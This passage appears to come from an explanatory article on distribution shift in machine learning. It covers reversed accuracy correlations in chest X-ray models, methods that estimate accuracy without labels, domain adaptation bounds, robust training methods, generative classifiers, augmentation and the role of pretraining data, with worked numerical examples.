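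Other datasets contained smaller subsets of this kind. In each dataset, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. This subset made up roughly half of a set of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs. In PACS, where models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, it made up only 6% to 8% of the 3,929 sketches. The correlation was about zero when they selected 60% of the sketches and 0.81 when they included all of them.

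Hard examples alone do not explain the reversals. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the examples that models got wrong most often, the correlation was close to zero but rarely negative. In random subsets, it stayed strongly positive. The reversals remained when the researchers used rank correlations, which outliers affect less. They weakened but did not disappear when the search used one family of architectures and the final measurement used another.

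### What a subset found by search can show

The low correlation persisted in new models, so the better models really do tend to do worse on the selected images. A search through tens of thousands of images will find patterns that are due to luck, but a pattern that depended only on luck in the models used for the search should disappear in new ones.

The 55,000 X-rays can, however, include many on which all the models do about equally well, as long as the better models do worse on enough of the others. The correlation also doesn't measure how much worse they do. If a better model were 5 points more accurate than a weaker one on the whole test set but 1 point less accurate on the selected 77%, it would have to be about 25 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. Nearly all of the improvement would then come from a minority of patients, while most of the others would lose very little.

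In an interview, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, made the stronger claim that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across 1,800 models, so it is compatible with this claim but does not establish it for any particular model.

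A reversal also doesn't prove that a spurious feature caused it, because wrong labels could have the same effect. Suppose some ambiguous X-rays are mislabeled, and a weak model recognizes the true condition in 60% of them while a strong model recognizes it in 90%. Scored against the wrong labels, the weak model gets 40% and the strong one 10%. This is a realistic concern, because radiologists in the study by Rafferty and Rajan disagreed with many public X-ray labels.

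The check with the most frequently misclassified images can't rule out wrong labels as a cause of the negative correlation. When an obvious image has a wrong label, nearly all models are marked wrong, so their scores hardly vary and the correlation is close to zero. Wrong labels on ambiguous images could still produce a negative correlation.

Another possible cause, that the search simply selected healthy patients, is unlikely because 39% of the selected X-rays had no finding, compared with 38% of all the X-rays. Selecting healthy patients would matter if models with better home scores reported abnormal findings more often, since those models would then do better on sick patients and worse on healthy ones.

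The evidence would be stronger if the subset matched a group that a doctor could identify in advance. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest. One pleural label applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all of them. That difference is too small to define the subset, but researchers could collect new X-rays of patients with these conditions, check the labels and see whether the better models again do worse. OODSelect can't test this by itself because it chooses images partly by whether the models got them right.

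### Predicting losses without labels

A hospital that installs a model has plenty of its own X-rays but may have few reliable labels for them. Several methods try to estimate the model's accuracy without labels from the new hospital. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labeled data from the model's original setting to find a confidence threshold such that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate on that data, 90% of its predictions exceed the threshold. If only 72% exceed it at the new hospital, ATC predicts 72% accuracy there. Another method, Agreement, estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer.

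*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across models. A method that scores 1 puts the models in the right order, but its estimates of the losses could still be far off.

| Dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
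| ImageNetV2 | New pictures, old procedure | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | One group of sick patients only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

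The methods work best on artificially damaged data, which earlier studies mostly used to test them. One of the ten methods has a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C, so it ranks the models well but in reverse order. Flipping its sign would make it useful there but would hurt it on the tissue samples and CheXpert, where its correlation is positive.

Yu and colleagues blame overconfidence for the failures on groups such as blond men. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as dark-haired, so a method based on confidence will overestimate the network's accuracy. To check whether small groups are a problem in themselves, they also tested five of the methods on single categories of PACS, which lack such a strong spurious correlation. The average correlation there was between 0.64 and 0.79.

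They offer a similar explanation for why nine of the ten methods worked on NICO++, a set of photographs with changing backgrounds. The changes in NICO++ mostly affect the inputs and leave the relation between input and label nearly intact.

If only the relation between inputs and labels changes, no method can detect the loss from unlabeled data, because the inputs look the same as before. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence, and different models agree as often as they did. Most of the losses that Liu and colleagues found in tabular data came mainly from this kind of change.

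It is often better to measure accuracy on a small labeled sample from the new conditions. If the model's true accuracy there is 70%, a random sample of 400 cases gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

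## What changes to data and training reveal about the causes

Several explanations can fit the same drop in accuracy. If one is right, removing the cause it proposes should make the drop smaller. Researchers have recovered some accuracy by recomputing normalization statistics, refitting the last layer or retraining on recent data, and have deliberately caused a failure by removing strong cyclones from the training data. Such tests need care because a change to the data or training can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shift in conditions.

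### A limit on the error under new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that shows which quantities an intervention could change. Let S be the training distribution, T the distribution in use and h a yes-or-no classifier from some family. With plenty of data,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The first term is the classifier's error on new cases from the training distribution.

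The second term, ½d, is a distance between the two input distributions. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees under S and how often it disagrees under T. It excludes differences between the inputs that no classifier in the family could turn into errors. It does not depend on labels, so one can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

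The third term, λ, is the error under S plus the error under T for h*, the classifier in the family that minimizes this sum. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well under both S and T.

The proof takes three steps. Under T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher under T than under S. Under S, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

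If the three terms are 5%, 10% and 4%, the error in use is at most 19%, but it could still be 5%.

Under concept shift, the distance d can be zero while the error is very large. In the first section's example of swapped labels, the inputs stay the same, so d = 0, but a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. Any classifier's errors before and after the swap add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. Matching the inputs can't help because they already match.

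### When matching the inputs does harm

Many adaptation methods train a representation that has the same distribution for the old data and for unlabeled new data. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which this ruins a solvable problem:

- The training inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is "yes" above −0.5.
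- The new inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is "yes" below 1.5.

The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both training and use. If the representation adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones, both sets lie evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But this matching turns a covariate shift into a concept shift, because "yes" now means above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in use, so any rule that is right in one is wrong in the other.

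Matching also fails when the label frequencies differ. Suppose fog appears in 5% of the training pictures and 30% of the pictures in use, and a classifier makes no errors on the training pictures. If the representation has the same distribution in both sets, the classifier also labels 5% of the pictures in use as fog, so it must mislabel at least 25% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound of this kind on the error.

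### Why reweighting fades

When rare examples have too little influence, the oldest remedy is to reweight them, for example by counting each one 20 times. In large networks, however, the effect fades as training continues.

The reason is the shape of the usual loss. For an example that the network already classifies correctly with margin m (the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one), the loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

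w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 20 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 20, or about 3. Training responds by making that example's margin about 3 larger than it would otherwise be. This matters when typical margins are around 2. A network that can fit every example keeps increasing its margins, and once they reach 300, a difference of 3 is only 1%. In the long run the boundary approaches the max-margin one, which doesn't depend on the weights.

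Reweighting can therefore counteract statistical skew, which comes from stopping training early, but not geometric skew, which is a property of the max-margin boundary. A small model that can't fit every example never converges to that boundary, so the weights still determine which errors it makes. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting worked better in small models.

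The result also depends on what one balances. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained networks from scratch and sampled each class equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9% on CelebA and from 53.3% to 58.1% on CivilComments, where the model labels online comments as toxic or not. On three other datasets, including Waterbirds, it had no effect or did slight harm. Blond men belong to the rarer class in CelebA, so balancing the classes gives them more weight. In Waterbirds, about 95% of each class still appears on its matching background after balancing, so the background predicts the label as well as before.

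### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses differences between training environments, such as hospitals or years, to search for a representation for which the same last layer is optimal in every environment. In Colored MNIST, the best weight on color is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in the training set where color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and log 9 ≈ 2.20 in the set where it does so 90% of the time. The best weight on shape is log 3 ≈ 1.10 in both. No single weight on color is optimal in both sets, so IRM should discard color and keep shape.

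Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the highest loss among known groups. VREX adds a penalty for differences in loss between environments.

In 2020, a benchmark called DomainBed cast doubt on training methods designed for new environments. According to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), it showed that carefully tuned ordinary training was more robust than these methods.

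Later results on tabular data look similar. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared average accuracy under shifted conditions on TableShift datasets. An ordinary neural network scored 73.3%, Group DRO 72.3%, IRM 64.9% and VREX 63.1%. Gradient-boosted decision trees, also trained in the ordinary way, scored 77.0%. These are averages over random settings, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning.

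Robust training can still help a lot where ordinary training leaves a large gap. Gourabathina and colleagues report that on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, ordinary training reached only 41.7% accuracy in the worst group. Group DRO reached 69.6% and IRM 71.4% when patients' race was the known attribute, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to about 81%. Refitting the classifier with balanced classes and no group information reached 74.6%, so much of the gain may have come from class balance. On the registry of heart patients, where ordinary training already reached 93.3%, IRM tuned using patients' sex lowered worst-group accuracy to 50.2%.

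Group DRO also depends on a complete list of groups. Suppose groups A and B are known, C is not, and all three are equally common:

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Second rule | 15% | 15% | 40% |

Ordinary training selects the first rule, which has the lower average error. Group DRO selects the second because its worst known error is 15% instead of 20%, but this choice quadruples the error in C. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, for at least one choice of omitted group, either the ordinary model is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse than the ordinary model on the omitted group. They don't claim that every omitted group does worse.

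### Hidden causes and inputs that are not causes

In several tabular benchmarks, models given all the inputs do better than models given only those that cause the outcome, even under shifted conditions. The opposite would be expected if spurious features were the main problem. Reddy and colleagues attribute this result to hidden confounding, in which something unrecorded affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

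Suppose y = x − 3u, where u is unrecorded and equals 0 in one state and 1 in another. In each state, x varies around u with a variance of 0.25. Within either state, y rises by 1 when x rises by 1. But the state with the higher average x has the lower average y, so a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

No function of x alone can be right in both states, because x = 0.5 goes with y = 0.5 in the first and y = −2.5 in the second. A method that accepts only relationships common to all environments would have to discard x. Adding an input that tracks the hidden variable u solves the problem, even if that input has no effect on y. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, IRM, VREX and Group DRO learned the wrong trend, as ordinary regression did. Ordinary regression learned the right trend when it was given summary statistics for each environment,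 and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved its predictions further.

The explanation also fits the employment model from West Virginia, which did worse in Maryland until Cai and colleagues added education to its inputs. An input that stands in for a hidden cause can help if it stays correlated with that cause. Not every correlated input is useful, though, and the color in Colored MNIST hurts accuracy because its relation to the label reverses.

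The support from real data is weaker. The decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy under shifted conditions using only the inputs that are clearly causes. Adding inputs that are arguably causes raised this to 76.7%, and adding the rest raised it to 77.0%. For the neural network, adding the rest lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. Nearly all of the benefit of adding inputs therefore came from ones that may well be causes.

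The paper's measurements of concept shift can't be right either. For seven of eight datasets, they imply that the environment adds about 1.9 to 2.1 units of information about the label once the inputs are known, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. The formal proof relies on two inequalities that hold together only when knowing the environment does not change how much the inputs reveal about the outcome, so the two-state example supports the paper's argument better than the theorem does.

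### Changing the objective

Ordinary classifiers learn P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, so they can stop learning about cows once grass predicts the label. A generative classifier learns P(x|y), or what the inputs in each class look like. To classify a picture, it estimates how probable the picture would be if it showed a cow and if it showed a camel, then uses Bayes' rule to choose. To model pictures of cows well, it has to learn the cow's shape, even when grass predicts the label well.

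Li and colleagues built such classifiers from image generators and small language models, trained from scratch. The table compares them with classifiers trained in the ordinary way. The harder test uses the group on which a classifier does worst, except that it uses samples from a new hospital for the tissue data and the worst region in later years for the satellite images.

| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, harder test | Generative, harder test |
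|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Tissue samples | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

For images, the architecture changed along with the objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A test on CivilComments kept the architecture and number of parameters the same. Training the model to predict the label from the text, P(y|x), gave 35.7% accuracy in the worst group, while training it to predict the text from the label, P(x|y), gave 61.4%. Training it to predict both the label and the text, without conditioning the text on the label, gave 35.4%, so learning to model text was not enough.

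The gradient from majority examples soon fell almost to zero in the ordinary model but not in the generative one, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts.

Some of the gain on CivilComments may come from the model flagging more comments as toxic. Average accuracy fell by almost 11 points. Because most of the comments are not toxic, flagging more of them tends to lower average accuracy and raise accuracy on toxic comments, even if the model has not learned better features.

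Generative classifiers are not always more robust. In a simulation where the stable feature was very reliable, a simple generative method almost ignored the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the stable feature four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers are also still too slow at classifying images for most practical purposes.

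### Changing the size of the steps

Barsbey and colleagues kept both the data and the objective fixed and changed only the learning rate. On a version of Colored MNIST in which color is misleading in 2.5% of the training pictures, accuracy differed between the best and worst learning rates by about 4 points for a simple network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for the larger ResNet-50. The larger networks have more ways to fit the training data, so it matters more which one training finds.

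In this account, large steps produce confident errors, which automatically reweight the training examples. Suppose a network classifies pictures by color alone, with a margin of 1. It gives the right answer a probability of 73% on ordinary pictures and 27% on the exceptions, where color misleads. An example's influence on training is one minus that probability, so the exceptions supply about 6% of the total influence. If the margin grows to 5, the probabilities become 99.3% and 0.7%, and the exceptions supply 79%. Large steps increase the margin quickly, before the network can memorize the exceptions one by one.

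In support of this, the networks in which the exceptions made up the largest share of the loss at some point in training were also the most accurate when color was no longer informative. This is a correlation across training runs, so it doesn't prove the mechanism. But the experiments with learning rates and objectives do show that skewed data is only part of the cause of shortcuts, since networks trained on the same data can rely on them to very different degrees.

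### Simple augmentation

Augmentation changes the training pictures at random, for example by cropping, rotating or recoloring them, and keeps their labels. If the colors are random, color no longer predicts the label, and the network also sees a wider range of inputs. The developer has to know which changes are harmless, though, because a network trained with random colors couldn't learn to read traffic lights by their color.

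Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods by training more than 100,000 models. They created the shifts in five datasets, for example by correlating an object's shape with its color or leaving a color out of training. Three other datasets have real shifts in wildlife camera photos, satellite images and tissue samples. The table shows average accuracy after the shift for networks trained from scratch and networks first trained on ImageNet.

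| Method | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | Real shifts, from scratch | Real shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation, average of four kinds | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

They conclude that simple augmentation did best overall on both artificial and real data. For real shifts, that holds only with pretraining. Without pretraining, none of the four kinds of augmentation beat the ordinary network, although the better ones fell short by less than the margin of error.

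Augmentation also improved accuracy in the tests without any shift, so it did more than remove shortcuts. It probably works partly by helping models learn more from a small dataset. This may also be why methods that helped with one type of shift tended to help with the others, even when designed for only one.

Pretraining mattered more than the choice among these methods. It raised accuracy in every row, by 8 to 18 points for real shifts.

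### Does broad pretraining teach extrapolation?

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may handle sketches well because it has learned what objects look like in general, or because it has seen many sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between these explanations by removing sketches, paintings and other drawn images ("renditions") from the training data.

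Earlier work had removed only the images in CLIP's training data that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP had still done well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 11 million, were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore labeled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and applied the classifiers to about 200 million images. They set the classifiers so that about 98% of the accepted images would be correctly classified. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on similarly cleaned test sets.

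| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Each row has the same total number of images, so the difference can't be due to training set size. Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to extrapolate to drawings therefore came from drawings in its training data.

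The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Similarly, in the cyclone experiment, training on strong storms in one ocean helped with storms in another.

A larger dataset of photographs didn't close the gap. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random web images, whether the training set had 4 million or 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result at larger scales, but today's largest models are far beyond the range they tested.

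Jeon and colleagues' results show why the content of the pretraining data matters. General-purpose models from 2024 or earlier, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, were used without training on the task. They averaged 82% on the datasets with artificially created shifts but only 32% on wildlife cameras, satellite images and tissue samples. Familiarity with similar images may not explain everything, however. ImageNet contains many animals but hardly any tissue samples, and pretraining on it still raised the average over the three real datasets, though that average doesn't show which of them improved.

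### What fine-tuning can undo

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning they continue training it on a narrower dataset for their own task. Fine-tuning can lose some of the benefit of broad pretraining, because it changes the features the model uses on the new data and leaves the others unchanged.

A tiny network shows how. Its output is

v · (a·p + b·s)

where p is the strength of a signal found only in photographs and s the strength of the matching signal in sketches. Pretraining has set a = b = 1, so the network represents both in the same way. The new task requires an output of twice the signal, the new last-layer weight v starts at zero, and the fine-tuning data contain only photographs.

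If the developer trains only v, it rises to 2, and the network is correct for both photographs and sketches. If the developer trains all the weights in small steps, v and a rise until v·a = 2, at about v = 1.25 and a = 1.60. But b stays at 1, because s was always zero in training and so b received no gradient. The network is then correct for photographs, and a held-out test on photographs would show no error, but its output for sketches is 1.25 times the signal instead of 2 times.

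Training only the last layer avoids this problem, but it can't improve features that are poorly suited to the new task. Fine-tuning all the weights doesn't always cancel the benefit of pretraining. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and trained others from scratch on the same limited data, and the pretrained ResNet-18 was about 8 points more accurate under real shifts.
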